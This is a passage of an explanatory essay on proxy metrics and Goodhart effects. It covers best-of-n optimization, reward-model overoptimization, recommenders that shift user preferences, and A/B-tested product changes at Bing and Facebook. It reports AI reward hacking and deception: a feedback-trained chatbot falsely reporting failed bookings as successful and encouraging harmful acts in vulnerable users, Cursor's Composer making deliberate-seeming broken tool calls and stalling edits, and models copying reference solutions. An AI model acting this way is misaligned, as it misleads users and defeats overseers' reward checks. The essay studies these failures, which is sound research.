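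The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test. Suppose one metric has a true correlation of 0.9 with the goal but a noise ratio of 3, and another has a correlation of 0.6 and a noise ratio of 0.2. The steadier metric scores higher in a small test, 0.55 to 0.45. With ten times as many users, the better-aligned one scores higher, 0.79 to 0.59. A firm may be optimizing a steady but poorly aligned metric only because it chose its metrics when it was small.

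Real tests can be much noisier than the example. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) analyzes 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando. Only about a tenth of the variation in measured effects on the company's main long-term metric reflected true differences between experiments. The rest was sampling noise, which makes up only a quarter of the variation in the example. If Zalando's effects were normally distributed, about nine tenths of a typical winner's apparent gain on that metric would be luck.

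Provenzano also shows how noise can make a proxy look better than it is. When a team measures the proxy and the goal on the same customers, chance moves both in the same direction, so they seem to agree. To avoid this, he split the customers in each experiment at random and compared the proxy's effect in one half with the goal's effect in the other. In a related check of how well the chosen proxies guided decisions, the standard method's apparent reward rose from 0.249 to 0.562 when he used the same customers to make the decision and to measure its payoff.

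The split also bears on the causal variant. People who click more may also buy more, even if a clickbait headline raises clicks and lowers purchases. Correlation across customers would then be a bad guide to the effect of a product change. At Zalando, it was a fairly good guide. Among 69 candidate proxies, those most closely linked to the goal among customers also tended to track it across experiments, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This result comes from one retailer, and a good ranking of proxies doesn't guarantee that pushing any one of them will help. The conference talk *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* points out that correlation doesn't show whether the goal will keep improving under stronger optimization.

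Firms have good remedies for noise. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, consider large-scale replication at Meta too expensive and instead shrink each estimate toward zero, more strongly when the test was noisy. A basic version would multiply the 2.64 by 1.5/2, the share of variance that isn't sampling noise, to get 1.98 without a retest. Like the retest, this would not correct the mismatch.

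Correcting a mismatch between the proxy and the goal requires data on the goal itself. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) proposes a weighted average of the two for companies that can measure the goal but usually find that changes in it are too small to detect. The proxy gets more weight the more closely the true effects on it have tracked the true effects on the goal in past experiments.

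### Comparing amounts of optimization

Picking from 20 versions is a small search compared with a training run. Researchers often compare the two by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a system's outputs have moved from where they started. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, averaged over the new outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

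For best-of-n sampling, in which a system draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the formula takes three steps.

1. Give every possible output a rank q between 0 for the worst and 1 for the best. A single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere.
2. The best of n draws has density nqⁿ⁻¹ at rank q, so an output there has become nqⁿ⁻¹ times as likely.
3. The logarithm of that is ln n + (n − 1) ln q. For the best of n draws, ln q averages −1/n, which gives

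KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 20 this is 3.00 − 0.95 ≈ 2.05 nats, and for n = 1,000 it is 5.91. In the earlier example, going from 20 versions to 1,000 would raise the winner's expected V from 1.32 to 2.29. The formula doesn't depend on the proxy's quality, so selecting the best of 20 counts as 2.05 nats whether the metric is perfect or useless.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had assumed was exact, is an upper bound on the divergence. If a model has only two possible outputs, both equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to come up twice.

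The best-known comparison with reinforcement learning dates from 2022 and used models of the GPT-3 generation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which predict which of two answers people will prefer and so serve as a proxy for human judgment. Since human labels are expensive, a large "gold" reward model took the place of the humans. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimized a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves:

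- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β the later decline. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, even though the procedure only picks among samples from an unchanged model. The researchers chose that curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. On a test question about what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34.

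Gao and colleagues link α to the regressional variant and β mainly to the extremal one, because optimization pushes answers beyond the proxy model's training data. Each optimizer therefore produces both variants. They calculated that periodically retraining the reward model on fresh human judgments would reduce the decline but not the regressional shortfall. They didn't expect adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. That warning matters more now because today's models are far more capable.

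Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gain or the same damage. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is unsuitable for comparing methods. Training can increase KL without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior greatly. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

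Later work supports much of this. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) adds to the doubts about KL by reporting that, at similar KL values, a model with 2.8 billion parameters showed severe overoptimization while a smaller and a larger one did not collapse immediately.

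Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy model. The main revision came from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which derived one. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Optimizing beyond about ln M nats brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on M fitted well for best-of-n and for an idealized form of reinforcement learning. That idealized form only reweights a fixed pool of sampled answers, so the results don't show whether real training uses KL differently.

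Their theory treats optimization as picking from a set of independent normal draws, much like the best-of-20 example. Under it, the gain is at most √(2K) standard deviations, which is 2.02 when K is 2.05 nats. A perfect proxy would achieve a gain of 1.87 standard deviations, and the noisy one achieves 1.32.

### How far a product team resembles a best-of-n sampler

A team that tests 20 finished designs side by side and ships the top scorer fits the formula closely, but most teams build on earlier winners instead. Suppose a team runs forty tests in a row, each choosing the better of two independent versions of a separate feature. Each choice adds ln 2 − 1/2 ≈ 0.19 nats, for a total of 7.7, while picking the best of forty complete designs adds only 2.7. If the features matter equally and their effects add up, the forty small choices raise the metric by about 3.6 standard deviations, while the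 single large choice raises it by 2.2. Counting variants can therefore greatly understate how much a firm has optimized.

The number of variants tested can also overstate the strength of selection. Twenty settings of one button may produce only three distinct experiences, in which case Beirami and colleagues' objection applies. Many teams ship a challenger only if it clearly beats the current version, and they may reject the top scorer if it does badly on guardrail metrics. A team can also reject a winner because someone understands why it won, which a sampler cannot do. In *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, Manheim notes that a long search may only mean that the search was inefficient.

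The model's least realistic assumption is that the options stay the same after the choice. That holds for a language model's answer when a program selects it, but a ranking rule's effects change because creators see what it rewards and users get tired of what it shows. A version worth 1.32 in the test may be worth less a year later, even if the test was accurate and the company hasn't changed the version since.

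## Trained models that exploit their own reward

A change in users can make a ranking rule work less well, but it can also raise the rule's score. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell argued that feed algorithms built to maximize clicks learn to change their users in ways that raise the score. People with extreme political views click more predictably, he wrote, so an algorithm gets more clicks by making its users more extreme.

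A model can learn this only if its objective rewards what users do later, and not just how they react to the current post. What the model shows must also affect that later behavior, and its training must be able to detect the effect. A feed can change its users a great deal without meeting all three conditions, in which case the change is a side effect.

### One-step and multi-step learners

Suppose Ana opens the feed once a day and sees one post. If it's a sunset photograph, there is a 20 percent chance she clicks on it. The first time she sees a jab at cyclists, the chance is only 10 percent, but the jab gets her interested in the quarrel, and from then on she clicks on jabs 30 percent of the time.

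A one-step click predictor estimates a click probability of 0.20 for the photograph and 0.10 for the jab. Its training gives the first jab no credit for later clicks, so the feed keeps showing photographs.

A bandit algorithm learns by trial which option currently gives the highest reward, and occasionally tries the others at random. Eventually it shows Ana a jab in one of these random trials. Her tastes change, and the bandit learns from later trials that jabs now earn a reward of 0.30, so it switches to them. This is the outcome Russell feared, but the bandit showed Ana the first jab by chance.

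Multi-step reinforcement learning values an action by its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each day counts relative to the day before. The expected totals are

- photographs every day: 0.20 / (1 − γ)
- jabs every day: 0.10 + 0.30γ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, photographs are worth 2.0 clicks and jabs 2.8, and jabs are worth more whenever γ is above 0.5. This learner will give up clicks today to change what Ana clicks on later, as Russell described. It can learn this strategy only if its data link what the feed showed her to something that changes with her tastes, such as her recent clicks by topic.

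Setting γ to zero should turn this learner into a one-step learner, but that doesn't always work. Krueger and colleagues tested it in a game where defecting adds half a point now and cooperating adds a full point in the next round. A learner that values only the current round should always defect. But when they used Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of each action, with γ at zero, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. It mostly repeated its previous action, so it was in effect comparing steady cooperation, which yields 0 points a round, with steady defection, which yields −0.5. A feed could make the same error if it shows Ana jabs day after day and measures their appeal to her after she has already changed.

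Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier sacrifices. This greatly reduced the problem in their simple tests but did not work in their simulated news feed.

### Doubts about deployed feeds

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sophisticated enough system would do what Russell described but doubted that existing ones did. Making people more predictable is hard, zdgroff argued, so any gain from it would be small compared with the noise in the data and with the gain from showing people what they already like. zdgroff also distinguished preferences from information, since someone who discovers a new channel may watch many more of its videos without any change in taste.

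A recommender can also learn new things about its users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that promoted certain content to some users. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. They attribute this to strong existing demand for the content, which the recommender had missed in routine use and began to serve once the promotion revealed it. This explanation accounts for a lasting change in what people see and do without requiring the system to have altered what they like.

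In a comment on zdgroff's post, reallyeli saw no reason to prefer Russell's explanation to the simpler one, that extreme political content gets clicks right away. To tell the two apart, reallyeli suggested giving an algorithm a choice between a post that will probably get a click and one that is less likely to get a click but polarizes the people who do click. Ana's photograph and her first jab would be such a pair. A one-step learner would choose the photograph, while a multi-step learner might choose the jab. The commenter wasn't sure that suitable posts exist.

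Another commenter, SamClarke, thought it didn't matter whether an algorithm radicalizes people "intentionally", because if changing users is a good way to lower the training loss, training may produce a model that does it, however one describes the model's goals. In reply, reallyeli dropped the word "intentionally" but still asked whether the best explanation of why training produced this model involves the change in users.

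Vendrov and Nixon wrote an essay urging people to work on aligning recommender systems, which they blamed for damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found their evidence thin and questioned whether there was much harm to explain. One of their linked sources was about phones, and Shah asked why recommender systems were to blame rather than, say, email. On October 18, 2021, Vendrov and Nixon added a note to the essay conceding that the evidence for harms directly attributable to recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative", but they maintained that their main argument did not depend on it.

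Shah and Vendrov still disagreed about what reinforcement learning adds. Vendrov said that recommenders trained with it, which were then a small but growing share of all recommenders, could carry out complex new sequences of actions toward an objective. Shah thought most such systems were better understood as repeating what had worked before.

The forum thread also mentioned a deployed system that does look ahead. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti et al., 2018) describes how Facebook replaced the supervised models that filtered some of its push notifications with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term value of each action. The network estimates the value of sending each candidate notification and the value of dropping it, and the system sends the notification if the first value is sufficiently higher. The reward increases with people's interactions and activity on Facebook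 and decreases with each notification sent. Facebook retrained the network every day on responses to its own decisions. In an A/B test, the new system initially performed as well as the old one and later outperformed it.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls Horizon the clearest public account of what such a system needs in production. Horizon includes a check for whether looking ahead could help, which searches for a recorded feature of the situation that the system's actions affect and that helps predict reward. Without such a feature, a bandit would do just as well.

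Facebook's objective therefore rewarded later behavior, which notifications plausibly affect. But the reported gains are in activity, which can rise because the network learned who responds to notifications, without any change in preferences. Optimizing for later behavior may also protect users. Narayanan reported that extra notifications reduced engagement in the long term. A one-step click predictor would miss that loss, but a learner with a long enough horizon could detect it.

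### Simulated users

Researchers can test whether a simulated recommender learns to change its users' preferences when it has the power to do so. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call user tampering learnable if a system can affect users' preferences and would earn more reward by doing so. A trained system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations don't affect preferences.

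Their simulated recommender offers one user 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds. The researchers built in one effect, based on studies of polarization: seeing articles from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on their own side's articles.

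After training with Q-learning, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of a session identifying the user's political leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which got few clicks. In the second half it showed articles from the user's own side, which now got more clicks. When the user was a centrist, whose preferences it could not usefully shift, it showed articles that matched the user's original tastes.

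Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation partly answers zdgroff's objection that the gains from tampering would be too small to matter. Repeated training runs kept arriving at tampering, even though it earned little more than a cruder policy that recommended at random for ten articles and then stayed with the source that had done best. However, they deliberately used a form of Q-learning that provably converges toward the best policy, in a simulated world with five users and three sources. A real feed is far noisier, and they say their simulation is less informative about how tampering would appear in practice.

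Language models can learn to exploit users without looking far ahead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when they heard about it. In therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded such answers, it learned to recognize those users from details of their background and behaved normally with the rest. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often missed the change.

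Each therapy conversation was a single exchange, so training could not have rewarded any effect on what the user did later. The chatbot learned which answer earns a good rating from which person, and a one-step learner can do that. A closer match to Russell's claim is a two-turn setting in which someone asks whether to try something harmful, acts on the advice and then rates the rest of the conversation. The simulated users enjoyed the harmful act and rated the chatbot more highly afterwards, so it learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. They consider their other simulated ratings plausible for at least a minority of people. (OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, the subject of a later section, involved real users.)

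### What recommenders learn from in 2025 and 2026

Several recommenders now trained by reinforcement learning optimize for near-term rewards. One is OneRec, from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. It generates a short code for the video it recommends, much as a language model generates words. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), Kuaishou deployed it in two feeds with 400 million daily users. When a reward model picked among OneRec's suggestions, time spent in the app was 0.54 percent higher in one feed and 1.24 percent higher in the other than under the existing system.

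*OneRec* (2025) describes the first version, which used a reward model that scored the whole list of videos for a session. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) adds a reward based on how long a person plays a video compared with videos of similar length in their history. If Ana watches a clip for longer than she watched 80 percent of clips of similar length, it scores 0.8, regardless of what she does the next day. *OneLoc* (2025) describes Kuaishou's recommender for local services, whose reward system scores recommendations partly by estimated sales.

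Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, train a model to recommend the next item, using a frozen teacher model to provide the reward. The method optimizes a short sequence of actions, which are the symbols in one item's code. The sequence ends before the user sees anything, so training gives no credit for effects on the user's later tastes unless the teacher's score already includes them.

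Conversely, an ordinary ranking model can have a longer horizon. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest added rewards for what people do later in a session, because full reinforcement learning remains difficult to run in production. One reward is a discounted sum of later saves, downloads and screenshots. If each save counts for 1 and γ is 0.9, a Pin that leads to a save one step later and another three steps later earns 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. Another reward penalizes Pins that people open for less than a second. In A/B tests, the new rewards improved engagement and measures of whether people return, and Pinterest now uses them in its home feed, search and notifications.

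Pinterest's models favor some Pins because of what people do afterwards, as Russell's argument requires. But the fact that an action followed a Pin doesn't show that the Pin caused it. Someone who saves many Pins in an evening might have done so whichever Pin came first. To judge whether a recommender could learn to change its users, it helps more to know which behavior the reward counts, and over what period, than whether the company calls its method reinforcement learning.

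Rewards based on user feedback don't need a learned reward model, whose errors training could exploit. The OneRec-V2 report says that such rewards can avoid reward hacking. But its feedback signal, play time, is still a proxy, and the clearest deployed case of reward hacking involved feedback from real users.

### Cursor's Composer

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Composer is its own coding model. Cursor first trained Composer in simulated coding environments, but users are harder to simulate than computers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the company now also trains Composer on real users' reactions.

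1. Users work with the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these interactions.
2. Cursor's software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's parameters toward higher reward.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of coding tests, in case it has become worse in some unexpected way.
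5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to users.

The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new checkpoints a day, and the model in training is nearly the same as the one that produced the data. Cursor reports that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response delays fell by 10.3 percent.

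Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in this reward pushed it back toward editing, however rarely it edited. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor's staff had not noticed the trend while monitoring and changed the reward.

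Jackson and colleagues attribute the missing limit to a quirk in the reward function that they don't explain. A reward that compares each edit with the average edit would have this effect. Once Composer avoids its riskiest edits, the average improves and the next riskiest edits fall below it, so Composer avoids those too, and the cycle repeats.

Cursor argues that real users make reward hacking easier to catch, because people trying to get work done notice when a model fails them, so each attempted hack serves as a bug report. That depends on someone tracking the right metric. Cursor was tracking how often Composer made edits, but the chatbot that misled 2 percent of its users would hardly have changed an average.

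Simulated training needed similar fixes. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team watched for new behaviors during training and added rewards to correct them, for instance when the model started leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. The team also penalized the model for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished, and tested whether it edited code when it should only have answered a question.

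### Whether Composer "figured out" the loophole

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" what a broken call would achieve and made such calls "deliberately". Training could produce the same pattern without Composer understanding what a broken call achieves. Suppose that on a task it cannot solve, Composer makes a valid but failing attempt 95 percent of the time and a broken call 5 percent of the time. Training penalizes the failed attempts and ignores the broken calls. If each update halves the ratio of failed attempts to broken calls, the share of broken calls rises from 5 percent to 10, 17, 30 and then 46 percent over four updates.

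No update in this example rewards a broken call. But probabilities must add up to one, so when training penalizes failed valid attempts on hard tasks, broken calls become more likely. On easy tasks, training rewards valid attempts, and broken calls become rarer. The trained model therefore breaks its calls mainly on tasks it would otherwise fail, which makes the behavior look planned. Counting broken calls as failures removes their advantage over failed valid attempts.

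*Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write fast code for graphics processors, reports a related mechanism. When a model cannot solve a task, a cheating answer may be the only one in its group to earn any reward. A common training method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If 8 of 16 answers earn a point, each of the 8 scores 1. If a single cheat earns the only point, it scores 3.9, so training reinforces it far more strongly. Cursor says it leaves out the division because it can greatly magnify small differences in behavior. In the Kevin project, a small model often copied the reference solution it was supposed to improve. A more capable model still left the difficult parts of some tasks untouched, until the researchers gave such answers zero reward.

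Composer may have recognized it was about to fail and chosen the broken call for that reason. Jackson and colleagues present none of its reasoning, and no test of whether a checkpoint would have stopped if told that broken calls now counted against it. Written reasoning might not have settled the question anyway. Williams and colleagues gave their chatbots a hidden scratchpad and found some passages consistent with strategic manipulation, but the most striking passages justified whatever training had rewarded. The published evidence therefore supports saying that Composer "learned" to make broken calls, but not that it "figured out" how to or did so "deliberately".

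The attribution to training is much firmer. The best explanation of the broken tool calls involves the penalty they escaped, whereas reallyeli found no such link for political feeds. Cursor's selection of checkpoints is an unlikely cause, since a model that breaks its tool calls or avoids editing should do worse on coding tests. Nothing in the account suggests that a change in users' behavior was the cause.

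Responsibility within the training loop is harder to divide between the model and the reward. Composer must already have made some broken calls, or training would have had nothing to amplify, and it must have been able to tell hard tasks from easy ones. The reward contained the loophole. Many capable models would meet those requirements, so the case is better evidence of a flaw in the reward design than of any special tendency in Composer. *SimHack* (2026) also found that a model's initial tendency to cheat was not enough to determine when reward hacking took off. Across 325 training runs on coding problems, with 33 different training recipes, the timing also depended on the recipe and on chance. Giving the model more attempts at each problem brought hacking on sooner, and arranging the problems from easy to hard made it worse.

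Composer exploited the way Cursor turned reactions into rewards, without needing to change what its users wanted. The case therefore supports Russell's general point that training finds unintended routes to reward, but not his specific claim about feeds. Users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but Cursor expects future versions to work for hours and receive rarer feedback on complete results. Rewards would then cover longer chains of actions, and training would have more opportunity to favor early steps that influence the user's final verdict.

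## Firms that select variants by A/B test

Cursor tests each new checkpoint before releasing it, so its selection loop acts as a check on its training loop. But a selection loop can also cause metric gaming by itself. A firm that ships whichever version scores best will sometimes ship one that scored well for a bad reason, even if its models never learned to exploit anything and creators haven't changed how they post.

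### From proposal to launch

*A/B Testing* (Quin, Weyns and colleagues, 2023), a review of 141 studies, divides an A/B test into design, execution and evaluation.

1. A team proposes a variant, such as a new layout or ranking rule. Most proposals fail. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve.
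2. The firm chooses the main metric, which largely decides whether a variant ships, and any guardrail metrics.
3. Engineers give the variant to a random share of users. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, starts with a small experiment and then expands it to about 10 percent of users. A test might last two weeks.
4. Analysts compare the groups, and managers decide whether to launch the variant, revise it or drop it.
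5. The winner becomes the version that the next proposal has to beat.

Microsoft's MSN Real Estate site tested six designs for a box that sent visitors to partner sites, which paid Microsoft for referrals. The winning design raised revenue per user by almost 10 percent because more people clicked on it. Microsoft could choose the winner without knowing why people clicked. This makes A/B testing useful, since people are poor at guessing which ideas will work, but it also means that a variant can win for a reason nobody would endorse.

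### When a worse product wins

Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, to increase its share of all searches and its revenue per search. Kohavi and colleagues report that when a bug in an experiment gave some users very poor search results, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were more relevant than the results around them.

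To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose someone has 20 sessions a month on Bing with 2 queries each, or 40 queries. If worse results make them enter 2.5 queries per session, the total rises to 50. If they later start using a competitor and have only 14 sessions a month on Bing, the total falls to 35, but a short test would end before that happened and show only the increase.

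Kohavi and colleagues concluded that Bing should increase sessions per user, because satisfied people come back, and reduce queries per session, as long as people still find what they need. The number of users can't serve as a metric in an experiment because the design fixes how many people are in each group.

Bing's staff recognized the bug and did not ship the worse version, but they would have selected it if they had followed the two metrics mechanically. The case also rules out the model and outside actors as the optimizer more clearly than most cases do, since no model had learned to make the results worse and no website had adapted to them.

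A large, unexpected gain can also be real. Kohavi's later book, also titled *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new layout for the titles of Bing's ads that triggered an automatic "revenue-too-high" alert within hours. Revenue had risen by 12 percent, worth more than $100 million a year in the US alone. Revenue alone could not have distinguished the new layout from the bug, but the gain held up in repeated tests, and key measures of user experience did not get significantly worse.

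### How small losses get past a guardrail

A firm can measure the right things and still make its product worse. In the earlier example, comments rise by about a fifth over forty tests while the share of users who enjoy the feed falls from 70 to 55 percent. This would happen if each of the forty changes raised comments by 0.5 percent and lowered that share by 0.375 percentage points, since 1.005⁴⁰ ≈ 1.22 and 40 × 0.375 = 15.

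Now suppose the team uses satisfaction as a guardrail and surveys 10,000 people in each group. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0065

or 0.65 points. A true loss of 0.375 points is smaller than that. If the guardrail blocks only statistically significant losses, each change has about an 8 percent chance of being caught, and about 37 of the forty will pass. To catch such a loss four times out of five, the team would need about 234,000 survey responses per group.

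The software records comments automatically for every user in the test, but satisfaction is harder to measure, so the team can measure a gain in comments far more precisely than a loss in satisfaction. The guardrail therefore fails even if everyone on the team cares about satisfaction.

A holdout, a group of users who keep the old version while everyone else gets the changes, helps with this. If 1,000 people in the holdout and 1,000 others answer the survey after all forty changes, the 15-point gap will be about seven times its standard error. The team would then know that the changes had done harm together, but not which ones to undo.

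### Effects that a longer test can also miss

Three of the four reasons Narayanan gives for why someone might quit a social media app illustrate the limits of testing. The first is that the recommendations are dull, which engagement metrics detect immediately. The second is that the recommendations are engaging at the time but leave the person feeling worse. An A/B test can often detect this because fewer people in the group shown those recommendations open the app on later days. The third is that the person realizes after six months that the app has brought no lasting benefit. Firms can rarely wait that long for a result, and they make many other changes in the meantime. Longer tests aren't always more precise, either. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key metrics, the uncertainty in the percentage effect did not shrink as a test went on.

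Narayanan's fourth person enjoys the app but quits because of the harm it does to other people or to democracy. He argues that no A/B test can measure such a harm, even in theory, because it affects both the treatment and control groups. Suppose a new ranking rule makes people ruder to all users equally, including those still on the old rule. Launching it to everyone would lower satisfaction by 4 points. In a test that gives the new rule to half of all users, both groups would lose 2 points, so the measured difference would be zero. A holdout wouldn't reveal this loss either.

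A leaked Facebook presentation from 2018 describes a slow, collective effect of this kind. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that the employee who wrote it considered the evidence for ranked feeds "extensive, and nearly universal", because usage fell immediately wherever the company turned ranking off. But ranking also hides posts from friends who don't interest a user, so adding such friends has almost no downside. The employee argued that this changed what being a friend on Facebook meant and discouraged people from sharing personal posts. Turning ranking off for a few people would not restore the old meaning. This is one employee's interpretation, and others disagreed with it, but it shows how every test could favor a feature that was making the whole network worse.

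Creators add a further complication because they have little reason to respond to a rule that applies to only a few users. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the resulting bias as

bias = effect measured in the test − effect of a full launch

Zheng and Zhao, of the gaming platform Roblox, describe a new thumbnail format that had no significant effect in tests before launch but a positive effect after it. They suggest that creators had updated their thumbnails to suit the format, and that the recommender had then given the improved content more exposure. They give no figures, and in their examples the tests underestimated the benefits. But a delay in creators' response can also make a harmful change look safe. For example, a higher reply weight might lower satisfaction by 0.2 points in a test on 1 percent of users, but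 by 3 points after a full launch, once creators learn to provoke replies. The test would then have understated the harm by 2.8 points.

Other harms, such as lost sleep or family arguments, happen off the platform and don't appear in the company's logs, so the comparison omits them unless the company asks users about them.

### Facebook's formula for meaningful interaction

Facebook adopted its best-known ranking metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), when people were commenting, liking and resharing less. In late 2017, its staff had little more than a month to decide how many points each action should earn. Drawing on internal documents, Metz describes how they did it in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict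 how many more original posts people would write as a result.

| Action | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The often-quoted weight of 30 for a reshare applied only if the person added something, such as a photo or about five words of text. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the people were, so an interaction between strangers counted only 0.3 times as much. A spokeswoman told Metz that before the launch, Facebook ran three tests with different strengths of the formula on some of its users.

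The change worked by the company's metrics. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that, in tests from August 2018, the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But Facebook surveyed its users repeatedly that summer, and many said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Facebook's data scientists also warned that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry and false posts. The company therefore had evidence within months that its proxy was diverging from its goal.

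Facebook's later decisions suggest that MSI was a means and usage was closer to the goal. The causal test described earlier is whether a team keeps pursuing a metric after it stops leading to anything else. In April 2018, Facebook found that MSI was reducing daily use among Android users in India. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with more recommended video. In early 2019, its ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer helped increase sessions, the number of times people open Facebook, and that changing how it ranked public content was a better strategy.

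MSI nevertheless became a target, and other changes were judged partly by their effect on it. One part of the formula boosted posts that were likely to draw comments or shares as they passed down a long chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for posts about civic issues and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When a team proposed extending it to other topics, Mark Zuckerberg was open to a test. But according to the team leader's memo, he said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." An internal Facebook note about a similar experiment lists "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions" among the outcomes to check, along with misinformation and inflammatory content.

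Facebook did not settle every weight by testing. In 2020, its staff considered whether an angry reaction should count for 0 or 0.5 and, according to a document, asked the communications team which was more "externally defendable". They chose 0. The selection loop therefore included people who could overrule a metric, though in this case they were thinking about the company's reputation.

### Safety changes that have to protect engagement

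A metric shaped a safety change at Facebook in a set of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the company asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. A team trained a model to predict these ratings and moved the posts it flagged lower in people's feeds.

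The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people opened Facebook less often. The team's summary called the results good except for the "decrease in sessions, which motivated us to try a different approach". The second version demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and the company approved it. A spokesman said that Facebook never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. That may be true, but here the team gave the drop in sessions as its reason for trying a weaker demotion.

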